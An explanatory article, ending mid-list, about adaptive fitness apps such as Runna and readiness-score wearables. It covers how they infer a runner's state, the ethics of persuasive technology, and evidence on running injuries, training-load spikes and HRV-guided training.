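# Adaptive apps that push users toward their own goals, and when they override users' limits

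## How these systems work and what counts as a limit

Many consumer apps begin by asking what the user wants to do, such as finish a marathon, lose weight, sleep through the night, or learn Spanish. This aim is the declared goal, whether the user enters it or someone such as a teacher enters it on the user's behalf. An adaptive system is software that changes what it asks of a user according to data about that user. These apps can do real good, because many people have trouble sticking to their goals and a program costs much less than a coach. They can also push someone too hard, or keep pushing after the person has had enough.

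### One runner and one loop

Suppose a woman signs up for a marathon sixteen weeks away and opens Runna, an app that writes training plans for runners. According to Runna's *Marathon Training Plan Guide*, she picks her race from a list, and the app fits the plan to the date and the hills on the course. She chooses a gentler or steeper build-up, the days on which she can run, and the number of runs she wants each week. Runna's *How to Use Your Training Calendar* recommends choosing the number she already does, or one more. The app now has her goal and some conditions on how she is willing to reach it.

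Then she links her watch, and every run arrives in the app as pace, distance and heart rate. A coach would want to know how fit and how tired she is, but no watch measures either directly, so the software has to estimate them. This estimate is the inferred state. Strava, an app for recording and sharing workouts, makes one kind of estimate by predicting a user's times at four race distances from the results of runners with similar training histories. Android Central's *Strava's AI Performance Predictions offer a grounded alternative to Garmin's Race Predictor* reports that the predictions change after each uploaded run, and also after three days without one. Runna uses a simpler method, comparing her faster sessions with the targets in her plan.

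Most of the plan follows a standard pattern regardless of the runner's data. Mileage rises, drops every three to six weeks to let the body recover, levels off, peaks, and falls again in the last stretch before the race. But if her fast sessions are consistently faster or slower than the target, the app recommends a new pace, and she can accept it or keep the old one. The app then compares her next run with the target in the same way, and the cycle repeats: goal, data, estimate, action, response, next action.

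The estimate of the user's state is the weak part of these systems, since the same behavior can have several explanations. TriDot, a training app for triathletes, automatically cuts future training when illness or injury has kept an athlete out for more than five days, according to TriDot's *Does the Schedule Adjust for Illness or Injury?* Athletica, another training app, also replans after missed sessions, but warns in its help pages that the software cannot determine how users feel. A blank week might mean flu, a work deadline or lost interest in running, which look the same on the calendar but call for different responses.

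Systems of this kind can adjust load, difficulty and prompts. Load is the amount and intensity of work that a user faces over a period. Raising it is how training works at all, because the body adapts to stress, and it is also how overuse injuries come about. Difficulty is how hard each single task is, such as the pace of an interval or the grammar in the next lesson. A good setting keeps a person improving. A bad one bores them, or makes them fail so often that they decide they have no talent for it. (In sport the two overlap, since a faster interval also adds load. In a language app a learner can do a great many very easy exercises.)

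Prompts, such as messages, reminders and badges, work on users' attention and motivation. A reminder may get someone out of the door who is glad of it an hour later, but it may also feed a compulsion or make a sick person feel guilty. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, points out that computers, unlike human persuaders, don't get tired or discouraged and can follow people into places like the bedroom. A coach who has texted four times without an answer will give up or call, while software can send a fifth message in the same tone as the first.

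### Three kinds of limit

A limit is a point past which nobody should push the user, or past which the user refuses to go. Bodily and psychological limits are points past which the user comes to harm. A stated limit is one the user sets in advance, such as "three runs a week". A refusal is a limit the user expresses in the moment. These limits usually agree, as when a runner's legs ache, the runner wants to rest, and the calendar has a rest day on it. Cases are difficult when the limits differ.

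Bone gives the clearest example of a bodily limit that nobody can feel. Running causes microscopic damage, which the skeleton repairs in a cycle that takes months. When damage occurs faster than repair, it builds up. *The Natural History of Bone Stress Injuries in Athletes* (Crunkhorn, Etxebarria and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sub-clinical" phase in which the injury has begun but the athlete has no symptoms. Swelling in the bone marrow, visible on MRI, may be present for months before any pain. In one group of junior cricketers, those with such swelling had a 20 times greater risk of a stress fracture in the lower back that season than those without it. The pain often starts as a mild ache after exercise, which athletes commonly ignore. *Stress Fracture in Athletes* (2026) reports that tired muscles absorb less of each impact, leaving more of it to the bone.

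So a runner can hit every target, report truthfully that she feels great, and be close to a fracture. Her data would look excellent.

A trace of bone damage is not enough reason for an app to stop someone training, because silent damage is common and mostly does not get worse. In *Bone stress injuries in asymptomatic elite recruits* (2005), researchers scanned 21 military recruits before a five-month training programme, six weeks into it and at the end. They found 75 bone stress injuries, of which only 30 had caused symptoms. Of 25 silent injuries of the mildest grade, 21 healed and three stayed as they were, even though the training continued. In *Asymptomatic tibial stress reactions* (2004), Bergman, Fredericson and colleagues found signs of stress in the shinbones of 43% of 21 symptom-free college distance runners, and those signs did not predict later injury. These groups are small, but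 a rule that benched every runner with a positive scan would have benched nearly half of the healthy runners in the second study. Crunkhorn and colleagues add that there is no agreed volume of training at which the injury becomes likely, though rapid, large increases in load can raise the risk. Runners do have a limit, but nobody can say in advance where it lies for a particular runner, and the app has only data from a watch, not a scan.

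In the opposite case, the user refuses although there is no danger. The same runner is healthy and rested on a wet Tuesday but does not want to go out. There is some physiological evidence that people stop before their bodies have to. *Imposed expiratory resistance, dynamic hyperinflation and locomotor power and fatigue*, a 2025 cycling experiment, found that volunteers who had pedalled to the limit of what they could tolerate could still produce more power than the task required, but only for three to five seconds. Ferguson, Wylde and colleagues (2016), in *No reserve in isokinetic cycling power at intolerance during ramp incremental exercise*, found no such reserve in endurance-trained men whose workload rose steadily until they gave out. It is therefore disputed how far people stop short of what their muscles can do, and a few seconds of extra power are a poor reason to run for another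 hour. In any case, the Tuesday runner's refusal does not depend on her muscles, since she may just want the evening off.

A stated limit can differ from both what a user wants now and what her body can handle. Suppose a runner tells the app in January that she will run three days a week. By March she feels strong and wants to add a fourth day, which her shins might or might not cope with. Stated limits are the easiest kind for software to obey because they are already entered as numbers, but interpreting them is harder. "Three days" may have been a promise to her family or a guess about her knees, and evidence from her training could justify revising only the guess.

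### Two directions of override

Overriding someone means acting against their limits or their present choice, for the sake of the goal or for their own good. Adaptive systems can do this in two directions.

These apps can push a user who wants to stop, though the push is usually mild. Runna's guide suggests that a runner with low motivation tell herself she will go out for just ten minutes, because momentum usually takes over from there. It also advises a runner with a sharp or unusual ache to ease off and rest. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but the runner has to work out which one applies to her that day.

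These systems can also hold back a user who wants to go on. Runna's calendar allows one planned run a day and lets users move a session by a week at most. The company says this protects the plan's structure and the runner's progression. *The Best Adaptive Training Plan for Runners*, a sales page from TrainAsONE, says the plan will automatically reduce intensity when recent runs show signs of overtraining, but it gives no figures on how often the software gets this right. A single device can both push users and hold them back. The heart-rate monitor that the Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg described in 1998 sounded an alarm whenever the wearer's heart rate went above or below a pre-set zone.

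Some overrides are easier to get around than others. Runna limits runners to one planned run a day, but they can add an extra "Instant Workout" to the same day. If an app cuts the plan without telling the runner, the runner can still get around the cut, but has no reason to try without knowing about it.

How an app responds when a user says stop depends on the controls its designers built. Runna's *Feeling Unwell?* describes a control called "Not Feeling 100%". For up to 14 days, the runner can reduce the difficulty, keep only easy and long runs, keep only short easy runs, or stop running, and then return to full training slowly, quickly or at a pace in between. These options are fairly generous, but Tom's Guide's *I’m deep into marathon training, fighting the flu* reports that the shortest adjustment was three days and that the app would not let the writer record as illness the two runs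 already missed that week.

The runner with the failing shinbone fits neither direction, because she wants to go on and the plan sends her out. Software can take a person past a bodily limit even when that person fully agrees to every step. Only a better estimate of that limit, or a more cautious rule about load for everyone, would prevent this. Responding better to refusals would not.

### Persuasion, nudges, manipulation and coercion

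The vocabulary for this kind of influence comes largely from Fogg. At the 1997 CHI conference on how people use computers, a small group discussing computers and persuasion agreed to call the subject "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg (1998) then set out the field in *Persuasive Computers*, defining a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that changes a person's attitudes or behaviours. He insisted that persuasion requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them.

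Fogg argued that machines have no intentions, so a persuasive machine's intentions come from people: the designer who builds it, someone who gives it to another person, or the user who adopts it to change their own behaviour. More than one of these sources can apply at once. The marathon app reflects the intentions of both the company and the runner, who may agree about the race but differ about, for example, how many months she should keep subscribing. A learning program that a school gives to a child reflects the school's intentions.

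Fogg was already worried about misuse. His examples included a slot machine with animation that makes gambling more compelling, so that the casino gains and the player loses. He wanted designers at least to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. His 1998 definition did not rule anything out, but his book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) defined persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviours without coercion or deception. By then the subject was moving into industry. MIT Technology Review (2010) reported that Fogg, as director of Stanford's Persuasive Technology Laboratory, had taught many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google or to found start-ups.

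Fogg later defined persuasion as voluntary, which leaves open how to tell whether a given app qualifies. Jacobs tries to answer that question. Bioethicists have often limited "persuasion" to reasons and arguments and called everything between argument and force "manipulation", which would make nearly every badge and reminder manipulative. Jacobs broadens persuasion to include framing, defaults, emotional appeals and peer pressure, on conditions adapted partly from the economist Richard Thaler. The technology must not significantly block or burden the user's options, users must know that it is trying to influence them and how, and the influence must serve their interests and match their own goals.

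A nudge is a prompt, default or framing that steers a choice but leaves every option open and easy to choose. For example, the app nudges the runner when it schedules the long run for Sunday but lets her drag it to Saturday. Whether this also counts as persuasion in Jacobs's sense depends on whether the runner knows what the default is for.

Jacobs defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, a definition borrowed from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. If an app learned that a runner gives in when she is lonely, and timed its messages accordingly without telling her, it would be manipulating her even if the messages were true and the running did her good. Susser and his co-authors think the deepest harm of manipulation is the loss of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions. Klenk and Hancock (2019),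 in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that whether manipulative technology has that effect needs to be tested empirically. Coercion leaves a person no real choice because the threat is irresistible. Consumer apps seldom have that power by themselves, but an employer or a court that requires someone to use one may have it.

Jacobs regards manipulation as always impermissible and coercion as almost always so. Persuasion is acceptable if the user consents to the goal, the persuasive techniques, the kinds of message and the use of their data, and can easily withdraw that consent later. Easy withdrawal matters more here than for most products because the technology is meant to change the person who agreed to it, and the changed person may no longer agree. Jacobs puts consent ahead of persistence, in reply to an anonymous reviewer who objected that easy withdrawal undercuts the persistence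 that makes these tools work. Jacobs also rejects the argument that anyone who dislikes an app can delete it, because some users come to rely on it or would face consequences for leaving, like someone recovering from burnout whose return to work depends on the program.

Williams (2013), in *Staying free in a world of persuasive technologies*, asked when a "nudge" becomes a "push", and identified the problem as designs that lead people towards goals they do not already have. An app can also act on an outdated request, even when the user declared the goal and Williams's concern therefore seems not to apply. For example, a runner who asks in January to train for a marathon knows more by March about her training, the winter conditions and her shins, but the app still acts on her original request. The question is at what point a system that serves a declared goal begins to harm the user or becomes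 paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good. The answer may depend on which kind of limit is at stake, how reliably the software can detect it, whether the system is pushing or holding back, whether the user can see this and decline, and who chose the goal.

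## Running plans that raise the load: the Runna app and the injury evidence

Training works by raising the load, so whether an app injures a runner depends largely on how fast the load rises and whether her data would show that it is rising too fast. Physiotherapists, coaches, journalists and Runna have argued publicly about this since early 2026, mostly with numbers that cannot settle it. A large study of runners with Garmin watches comes closer to settling it, but did not cover Runna.

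### How Runna sets a plan and changes it

Runna said in a statement printed in TechRadar's *Are AI training apps like Runna putting you at risk of injury?* that experienced coaches design its plans and an algorithm then adapts them to each runner's progress, feedback and performance. The company has not published the algorithm, so outsiders can't tell which decisions follow fixed rules and which ones the software learns from runners' data, as the running-technology blog the5krunner (2026) points out in *Is Runna AI?*.

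The inputs to Runna's plans are public. A new user enters her race, the days she can run, her current ability and her experience, then picks a training volume and difficulty, which she can change at any time. She gives her ability mainly as an estimated race time. Runna uses that one estimate to set her pace for every distance, including the 5 km and the marathon.

Runna recommends a slower pace to runners who keep missing their targets. Steph Kessell, its head coach and a former Olympic marathon runner, said in Tom's Guide's *Runna just announced a new partnership* that the app may also suggest that runners move up if they are doing more than they committed to.

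Both triggers depend on what the runner has managed to do. A woman with early, painless bone damage can still hit her paces, so the first trigger never fires. If she adds extra runs, the second may prompt the app to suggest more. The extra running may mean she can handle more, but it may also be what is about to injure her.

In *Do running apps cause injuries?*, Chinmay Gupte, a knee surgeon at Imperial College London, explains that a recent race time measures performance, which is a poor guide to what tissue can tolerate. The heart and lungs get fitter within weeks, while tendon, bone and cartilage take months to adapt. *Increasing Weekly Mileage?* (2026), from HSS, a New York hospital that specialises in bones and joints, makes the same point and adds that most running injuries are in tendon, ligament or bone.

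A keen cyclist who starts running in the spring may by summer match the 5 km time of a neighbour who has run for ten years, because cycling has already trained her heart. But her shins have had only about three months to adapt to running. An app that knew only their race times would give the two women the same paces. Runna also asks about running experience, which should lead to different plans, but nobody outside the company knows how much the answer changes them.

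Kessell told Tom's Guide that many of her rivals at the Tokyo Olympics ran more than 100 miles a week, but that her own body could not take that much. All of these women were fast enough for an Olympic marathon, so their race times would have been little help in predicting who could handle that mileage. Kessell said that she knew her own limit and that a beginner doesn't have that knowledge.

Gupte worries most about people who have had surgery. Someone who has had a torn knee ligament rebuilt often still runs unevenly after passing the usual tests for returning to sport, and a 10 km time does not show this. Runna now asks users about past injuries when they sign up. Gupte thinks this is sensible, but doubts that a questionnaire can replace an examination for the people who most need one.

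### The complaints and Runna's changes

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that physical therapists were seeing several Runna-related injuries a week. According to the5krunner's *Runna: Is Your AI Marathon Training Plan Injuring You?*, the injuries included stress fractures, shin splints and Achilles tendinopathy, a painful condition of the tendon above the heel. These injuries are typical when training load rises faster than the body can adapt. Runna had about two million monthly users by then, and Strava had bought it the year before.

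Runna responded by adding features that let users lower the intensity of their plans. The blog called the change sensible but made under outside pressure, and argued that a company with so much data could in principle have looked for signs of overtraining across its users before clinicians noticed the results.

Lily Canter, an England Athletics running coach, told TechRadar that neither AI plans nor off-the-shelf plans can detect whether a runner is tired, stressed, or eating and sleeping badly. Readiness scores, which estimate recovery from measures such as heart rate and sleep, are an attempt to fill this gap. Canter also thought that many beginner plans of both kinds were unsuitable. Runna replied that its plans include recovery, that users can adjust volume and difficulty throughout, and that they can select "Not Feeling 100%" when they are ill or have aches.

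The Times then ran its own report, quoting a coach who said that about one in five of her clients were former app users and a physiotherapist who said that about half of new running clients were following app plans. In Gupte's summary, the company said that running always carries some risk, that sleep, nutrition, stress and old injuries affect that risk, and that runners should get professional help early when something feels wrong.

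In the summer of 2026 Runna announced a review of its training logic by Loughborough University, led by the exercise physiologist Richard Blagrove. The review covers how plans increase pace and distance, distribute hard running, and build in recovery. the5krunner's *Runna's Loughborough review targets its injury-prone areas* (2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal had named the same three areas as the source of the injuries. By 12 November the first changes were live. Runna had lengthened the return to training after "Holiday Mode", capped one weekly session in its seven-day plans, and taken on Stanford Lifestyle Medicine as a second academic partner.

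An intensity setting helps a runner who already suspects that her plan is too hard. The novices in the injury stories are the least likely to suspect this, and the5krunner observes that many of them treat the app's output as an instruction. A slower return from holiday, by contrast, applies to everyone who takes a holiday, including runners who would never have opened the settings.

### Injury counts without a denominator

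As Gupte argues, neither figure in The Times shows that apps injure people, because The Times doesn't give the total number of runners the injured ones came from.

Suppose half of a physiotherapist's new running patients follow app plans. If half of all local runners do too, app users are getting hurt at the same rate as other runners. If only a fifth do, app users are getting hurt at four times the rate of the others, and if 70% do, at less than half the rate. The physiotherapist would see the same mix of patients in all three cases. Even this comparison assumes that app users and other runners are equally likely to book an appointment and are otherwise similar, but apps attract beginners, who get hurt more often whatever plan they follow.

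The coach's figure is even weaker evidence. People tend to hire a running coach when something else has not worked, so former app users are bound to be among the clients.

Gupte also points out that almost every critic quoted was a running coach, who sells the service that the app displaces, and that at least one was developing a rival product. The well-known runner whose stress fracture set off the debate blamed her own intensive training, not the app. The critics may still be right, and clinicians are usually the first to see a real pattern. But nobody has published a study that tests the claim by comparing the injury rate of Runna users with that of similar runners on another kind of plan over the same weeks.

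Running injures many people even without an adaptive app. The5krunner cites a study of runners preparing for the Utrecht marathon and half marathon, in which nine in ten reported an injury or illness over 16 weeks. In a study of New York City Marathon runners, 48% had an injury that interfered with training, and about 9% had one that kept them from finishing. Runna has two million users, so therapists would see some of them every week even if its plans were as safe as any others.

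### The company's 43%

Runna estimates that its users report 43% fewer injuries per 1,000 hours of training than a benchmark published in the journal *Sports Medicine* in 2015. That benchmark is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, and it gives rates of 17.8 injuries per 1,000 hours for novice runners and 7.7 for recreational runners. For someone who trains four hours a week for sixteen weeks, the novice rate works out to a little over one injury per plan, and the recreational rate to about one injury for every two plans.

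Runna has not said which rate it used. According to the5krunner, 43% below the novice figure is about 10.1 injuries per 1,000 hours, and 43% below the recreational figure is about 4.4. If Runna compared itself with novices but most of its users are recreational runners, its claim could be true even though its injury rate was roughly 30% higher than the recreational figure.

The comparison has other problems. The company publishes its own injury rate, based on what users report, and a runner who deletes the app because of a sore shin may never report the injury. Studies also define injury so differently that pooled benchmarks are unreliable. Abrahamson, Lindman and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self‐Reported Training Characteristics*, note that earlier studies put the share of runners who get injured anywhere from 3% to 85%, and attribute the spread to differences in design, definition and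 length of follow-up. A 43% gap between two studies that counted injuries differently may not reflect a real difference in injury risk.

### What the Garmin study measured

Coaches have long used the 10% rule, under which runners increase their weekly distance by no more than 10% a week. More recently, many have used the acute:chronic workload ratio (ACWR), which divides the latest week's training by the average of the weeks before it. According to Aarhus University's *Everything we thought about running injury development was wrong, study shows*, sports watches now use this ratio to warn people about injury, although it came from team sports and a study of 28 participants.

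Sources disagree even on what the standard advice is. The Danish university describes it as a rise of at most 20%, while *How much running is too much?*, Pollen's review for physiotherapists, describes it as a rise of at most 50%.

Frandsen, Hulme and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *How much running is too much?*, tested both ideas against a third. They followed 5,205 adult runners (average age 45.8, 22% women) for up to 18 months and collected 588,071 runs from their Garmin devices. The runners filled in a weekly questionnaire, and an injury counted if pain had made them cut back on running. By the end, 1,820 runners (35%) had been injured. According to Physiotutors' *Running Injury Prevention* (2025), a detailed summary for clinicians, 72% of the injuries came from overuse and the rest from accidents such as falls.

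After each run the researchers worked out three ratios:

- the distance of that run, divided by the longest run in the previous 30 days
- the past week's distance, divided by the average of the three weeks before it (the ACWR)
- the past week's distance, divided by the previous week's distance

Every ratio fell into one of the same four groups. The reference group covered any decrease and any increase up to 10%. A small spike was an increase of more than 10% and up to 30%, a moderate spike more than 30% and up to 100%, and a large spike more than 100%. A statistical model compared how often overuse injuries occurred in each group, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index, experience and previous running problems. The result is a hazard rate ratio, where 1.5 means the injury rate was 50% higher than in the reference group.

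For single runs, the injury rate ratio was 1.64 for small spikes (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.05), 1.52 for moderate spikes (1.16 to 2.00) and 2.28 for large spikes (1.50 to 3.48). The week-to-week ratio had no relationship with injury. Larger jumps in the ACWR were associated with lower injury rates.

The measures can give different results for the same runner. Suppose a runner does four runs of 10 km in a week, and 10 km is also her longest run in 30 days. The next week she does three runs of 8 km and one of 16 km. Her weekly total is still 40 km, but the long run is 60% longer than her longest run in the previous 30 days, which is a moderate spike. The table assumes that she had been running 40 km a week for a while. Another runner does 50 km in one week, including a 15 km run, then two light weeks of 20 km, then 45 km with another 15 km run.

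| Ratio | 40 km a week, one run of 16 km | Back to 45 km after two light weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Single run ÷ longest in 30 days | 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 | 15 ÷ 15 = 1.0 |
| Week ÷ previous week | 40 ÷ 40 = 1.0 | 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25 |
| Week ÷ average of previous three (ACWR) | 40 ÷ 40 = 1.0 | 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 |

Software that tracks weekly totals would warn the second runner but not the first, which is the opposite of what the Danish team's findings imply.

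The second column may also explain the odd result for the ACWR. Running with Rock's *How Much Running Is Too Much?*, a blogger's critique of the study, argues that a very high ratio is rare except after a holiday or a taper for a race. Those runners are returning to distances they handled a month earlier, so their risk is probably low. Runners who really are building up tend to add a little every week, so their ratio puts them in the reference group. If this is right, the result doesn't show that jumps in weekly distance protect runners.

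### How far to trust it

The single-run result has weaknesses too. The researchers linked each injury to the runner's most recent run, up to ten days earlier. As Running with Rock points out, if someone overdoes it on Sunday and first notices the pain after a short jog on Tuesday, the study would attribute the injury to the jog. That error would probably hide part of the effect of long runs, so the true ratios could be higher. It is unclear which way the other gaps would shift the ratios. The model leaves out speed, hills, surfaces and shoes. The participants volunteered through Garmin newsletters, running clubs and magazines, and they had nearly a decade of running experience on average, unlike the beginners in the Runna stories.

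The study was also observational. People who suddenly double their longest run may be careless in other ways, or may have entered a race late and be rushing all their training. BMJ's *How much running is too much?*, a blog post by two of the study's authors, acknowledges that other studies need to confirm the finding.

The university's press release overstated the findings. It describes the risk as rising exponentially with the size of the jump, but moderate spikes had a slightly lower ratio than small ones, and all three intervals overlap. It also presents increases of 1% to 10% as risky, although the paper, in a passage that Running with Rock quotes, gives a 19% higher rate for them that was not statistically significant.

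The claim that overuse injuries happen suddenly, often in one session, is hard to reconcile with evidence that bone damage can build for months before anything hurts. The questionnaires recorded when runners cut back because of pain, which may not be when the damage began. A long run might cause an injury, or it might be the run on which an older injury starts to hurt. If the second is common, a cap on long runs would delay some injuries without preventing them.

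The risk of injury on any single run is small, at roughly one in 450 (about 1,300 overuse injuries in 588,071 runs). If spikes do cause the extra injuries, an app would have to shorten something like 700 small spikes, or about 350 large ones, to prevent one injury. Most of the runners it held back would have been fine, so it matters how much the app asks them to give up. Shortening a run by 2 km is a small sacrifice, but cancelling a race would be a much larger one.

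Other studies differ on which measure to use. *Predicting self‐reported injury status among runners training for the New York City Marathon* (2026) suggests keeping the ACWR below 1.3, although the Danish data linked higher ratios to lower injury risk. *Assessing the relationship between training load and injury in ultramarathon runners* (2025) found that sudden changes in the ratio had little effect, and that runners with lower loads were at higher risk. A November 2026 paper, *Training load, strength training, and perceived recovery in relation to injury occurrence*, describes the ratio as still widely used despite mixed results across sports.

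The models in the New York paper could not accurately predict who would get hurt among runners who had not already changed their training because of a problem. Pain was one of the strongest warning signs, and many runners who felt pain and kept training as before later developed an injury. A watch does not record pain, so an app has to ask about it or wait for the runner to open a menu and report it.

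### Structured programs and weekly distance

Abrahamson and colleagues used the same Garmin project, with 7,391 runners, to ask who gets hurt over the first 1,000 km. The overall answer was 57.8%, after allowing for people who dropped out along the way. Among runners who followed a structured program the figure was 56.8%, and among those without one it was 61.2%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points in favour of the programs, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 7.8. (The abstract is easy to misread here, because it lists 4.4 as a positive number beside two negative ones that also stand for fewer injuries. The full results leave no doubt.)

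This is only mildly good news for apps like Runna. The runners answered one question about how they structured their running, and three-quarters said they had a program, which could have been a coach's schedule or a page from a magazine. Careful people may also be more likely both to follow a program and to avoid injury. In these data, from 2019 and 2020, following a program wasn't associated with more injuries, but the data can't show whether an adaptive plan does better or worse than a fixed one.

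In the same paper, runners with higher weekly mileage got hurt less often over the same distance, but much more often per week. Of runners whose biggest recent week was under 15 km, 69.4% got hurt within 1,000 km, against 37.8% of those who had run more than 105 km in a week. But the first group would need well over a year to cover 1,000 km, while the second could do it in about ten weeks. The high-mileage runners had also already tolerated that much running, so a plan that took a 15 km runner up to 105 km would not give her their lower injury rate over the same distance. Runners with less than a year's experience had one of the highest injury rates in the study, 69.1%, and an app that promises to get beginners to a first race will have many such users.

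### The 10% ceiling and the marathon

Gupte concludes from the Danish study that runners should make each long run no more than about 10% longer than their longest in the past 30 days, even if their plan sets a greater distance. He warns that a fortnight off resets the longest recent run without the plan accounting for it. The reset is only partial after two weeks, since some runs from before the break still fall within the 30 days, but after a month off there is no recent run to compare with. Runna's longer return from Holiday Mode addresses this situation, though the company has not said whether the study was the reason.

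Nielsen, who co-wrote the study, would like watches to do the checking during the run, showing a green, yellow or red light as the distance grows. Runners could still ignore the light. The team plans to give its algorithm away.

Building the ceiling into the plan is harder, because the runner has also asked to train for a marathon. If her longest run is 10 km, she needs twelve increases of 10% to reach 30 km in training. Her race is sixteen weeks away, but three weeks of tapering and a lighter week in every four leave about ten weeks for building up. At one increase a week, she gets to 26 km. The marathon is 42.2 km, which is 62% further, and even a runner who had reached 30 km would face a 41% jump on race day. To stay under the ceiling in the race, she would first have to run more than 38 km in training.

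Easing off has its own drawbacks. *Training for a (half‐)marathon* (2020) notes that high training volume goes with better marathon times and more injuries, and that some Dutch runners now prepare with fast training and no run longer than 14 km, about a third of the marathon distance. An app that treated the 10% ceiling as a strict rule would have to tell the runner with the 10 km long run at sign-up that sixteen weeks is not enough.

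## Readiness scores and the detection of overtraining

Readiness scores on watches, rings and wristbands, also called recovery scores, are meant to account for a runner's condition on the day, which a distance limit does not. A new score appears every morning, and some software then adjusts the day's training to match.

### From a night's sleep to a training load

Google's Health app, which works with Fitbit trackers and Pixel watches, computes readiness from heart rate variability, resting heart rate and the past week's sleep. It compares each measure with the user's baseline, which takes seven nights to set up and gets more accurate over about a month. Google counts a score of 65 or more out of 100 as high and 30 to 64 as moderate, and advises users who score below 30 to rest or move gently.

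An earlier version of the score also counted recent activity. Google replaced that with resting heart rate, so the score now depends on how the body responded to yesterday's training, regardless of the amount. This makes sense because two people can respond very differently to the same run. But a runner who has just run 60% farther than on any run in the past month can still wake up to a high score if she slept well and her heart readings are back to normal. The Garmin study linked jumps of that kind to more injuries.

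WHOOP, which sells a wristband, also uses breathing rate in its Recovery score, which it sorts into green (67% and above), yellow (34% to 66%) and red (below 34%). *Linking Attainment of Wearable-Derived Sleep and Physical Activity Recommendations with Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* (2026) describes how WHOOP measures the day's load as "Strain", a score from 0 to 21 based on heart rate, and recommends more Strain on mornings when Recovery is higher. The company calls exceeding the recommended Strain "overreaching", a term sports scientists reserve for a fall in performance that lasts days or longer. Google says the coach in its paid version adjusts the user's training based on the readiness score to prevent overtraining.

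Neither company publishes its formula, and the weights can change the advice a user gets. Suppose a runner scores 40 out of 100 for heart rate variability, 60 for resting heart rate and 90 for sleep one night. One hypothetical set of weights (60%, 20% and 20%) gives her an overall score of 54, while another (30%, 20% and 50%) gives her 69. Under WHOOP's bands, the first score is yellow and the second is green, so she would get different training targets.

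Schaffarczyk and Sperlich (2026), in *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training*, reviewed the evidence on training guided by these signals. They found that companies disclose little about how they weight the inputs, and that few independent studies have checked whether the scores reflect a user's condition or improve training decisions. They also warn about double counting. A bad night's sleep tends to lower heart rate variability, so a formula that includes both may penalise the user twice for the same night.

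A readiness score may not be valid even if the sensor behind it is accurate. Lepley, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, distinguish the accuracy of the signal from whether the final output represents what it is named after. WHOOP's heart rate readings agree 99% with an electrocardiogram, and its detection of sleep agrees 86% to 89% with a laboratory recording, but there is no laboratory recording of readiness to compare a score with. *Implementing Meta-Session Autoregulation Strategies for Exercise* (2024), a review of experiments that adjusted exercise to readiness, found that none of them gave any information on the validity of its readiness measure.

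### What heart rate variability can and cannot show

The time between heartbeats varies even in a heart beating at a steady 60 times a minute, and this variation is called heart rate variability (HRV). Most devices calculate it as RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. If four gaps between beats last 1,000, 1,050, 980 and 1,040 milliseconds, the successive differences are 50, −70 and 60. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives about 61 milliseconds.

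Heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between heartbeats, comes largely from the parasympathetic nervous system, which slows the heart at rest. The gaps between beats tend to vary more when this system is active and to become more even under stress or fatigue. A falling HRV may therefore mean that someone has not recovered from training.

Schaffarczyk and Sperlich list illness, alcohol, the menstrual cycle, sleep, hydration, noise, temperature and light as other possible causes of a fall in heart rate variability (HRV). A rise isn't always a good sign either, since HRV has gone up both in athletes who were improving and in athletes whose training had temporarily worsened their form. HRV also reveals little about whether muscles have repaired themselves or refilled their stores of glycogen, the carbohydrate they burn. WHOOP acknowledges that its score doesn't measure muscle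 soreness. The wristband's data reveal even less about bone, so a runner with painless damage in her shin gets no warning from it.

In some people, a low HRV reading is a sign of good recovery. *Heart Rate Variability-Guided Training for Enhancing Cardiac-Vagal Modulation* (Manresa-Rocamora et al., 2021) describes a saturation effect, in which parasympathetic activity is so strong that HRV falls while resting heart rate is low. A program that used only HRV would advise such a person to take it easy when she was thoroughly rested.

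### Trials against a fixed plan

In the usual experiment, one group follows a fixed plan and the other adjusts the same plan according to HRV. The researchers first record each athlete's HRV to establish a normal range. When a reading falls below that range, an athlete in the second group replaces a hard session with an easy one or a rest day.

Manresa-Rocamora and colleagues pooled eight such trials and expressed the difference between the groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small. HRV guidance had an advantage of 0.13 for maximal oxygen uptake, a standard measure of aerobic fitness (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.39), and 0.20 for endurance performance (−0.09 to 0.48). An advantage of 0.20 would put the average HRV-guided athlete ahead of about 58% of those on the fixed plan, but both intervals include zero. Another meta-analysis from the same year, which Schaffarczyk and Sperlich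 summarise, found a slightly larger benefit for the pace or power that athletes can sustain, but also signs that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished.

Weak evidence suggests that HRV guidance protects the people least suited to a fixed plan. In one trial of cyclists, performance declined in one of the seven who followed HRV guidance and three of the eight who followed a fixed plan, but these numbers are too small to rely on. None of the pooled trials lasted longer than eight weeks, and only one used assessors who did not know which group an athlete was in.

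HRV guidance may also let people improve as much with fewer hard days. *High-Intensity Functional Training Guided by Individualized Heart Rate Variability* (2021) describes a nine-week trial with 30 scheduled sessions. The HRV-guided group did 17 of them at reduced intensity and had about 14 fewer hard days than the group on a fixed plan, but improved about as much. This helps people who dislike hard sessions or get hurt in them. But the trial had no group that took 17 easy days at random, so perhaps the fixed plan was harder than it needed to be, and choosing the easy days by HRV was no better than choosing them at random.

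The most impressive result comes from a trial that did not rely on HRV alone. Nuuttila, Nummela and colleagues (2022), in *Individualized Endurance Training Based on Recovery and Training Status in Recreational Runners*, recruited 40 runners. After a three-week preparation period, all of them did six weeks that built up volume and six weeks of intervals. For half of them, the researchers checked three signals every Monday and Thursday and then raised, held or cut the load:

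- overnight HRV, which had to stay within half a standard deviation of its four-week average (a reading above the range also counted against the runner)
- the runner's own ratings of fatigue and muscle soreness, which could not exceed 5 on a scale of 1 to 7
- heart rate at a given running speed, which could not rise by more than about three or four beats a minute over the previous fortnight's average

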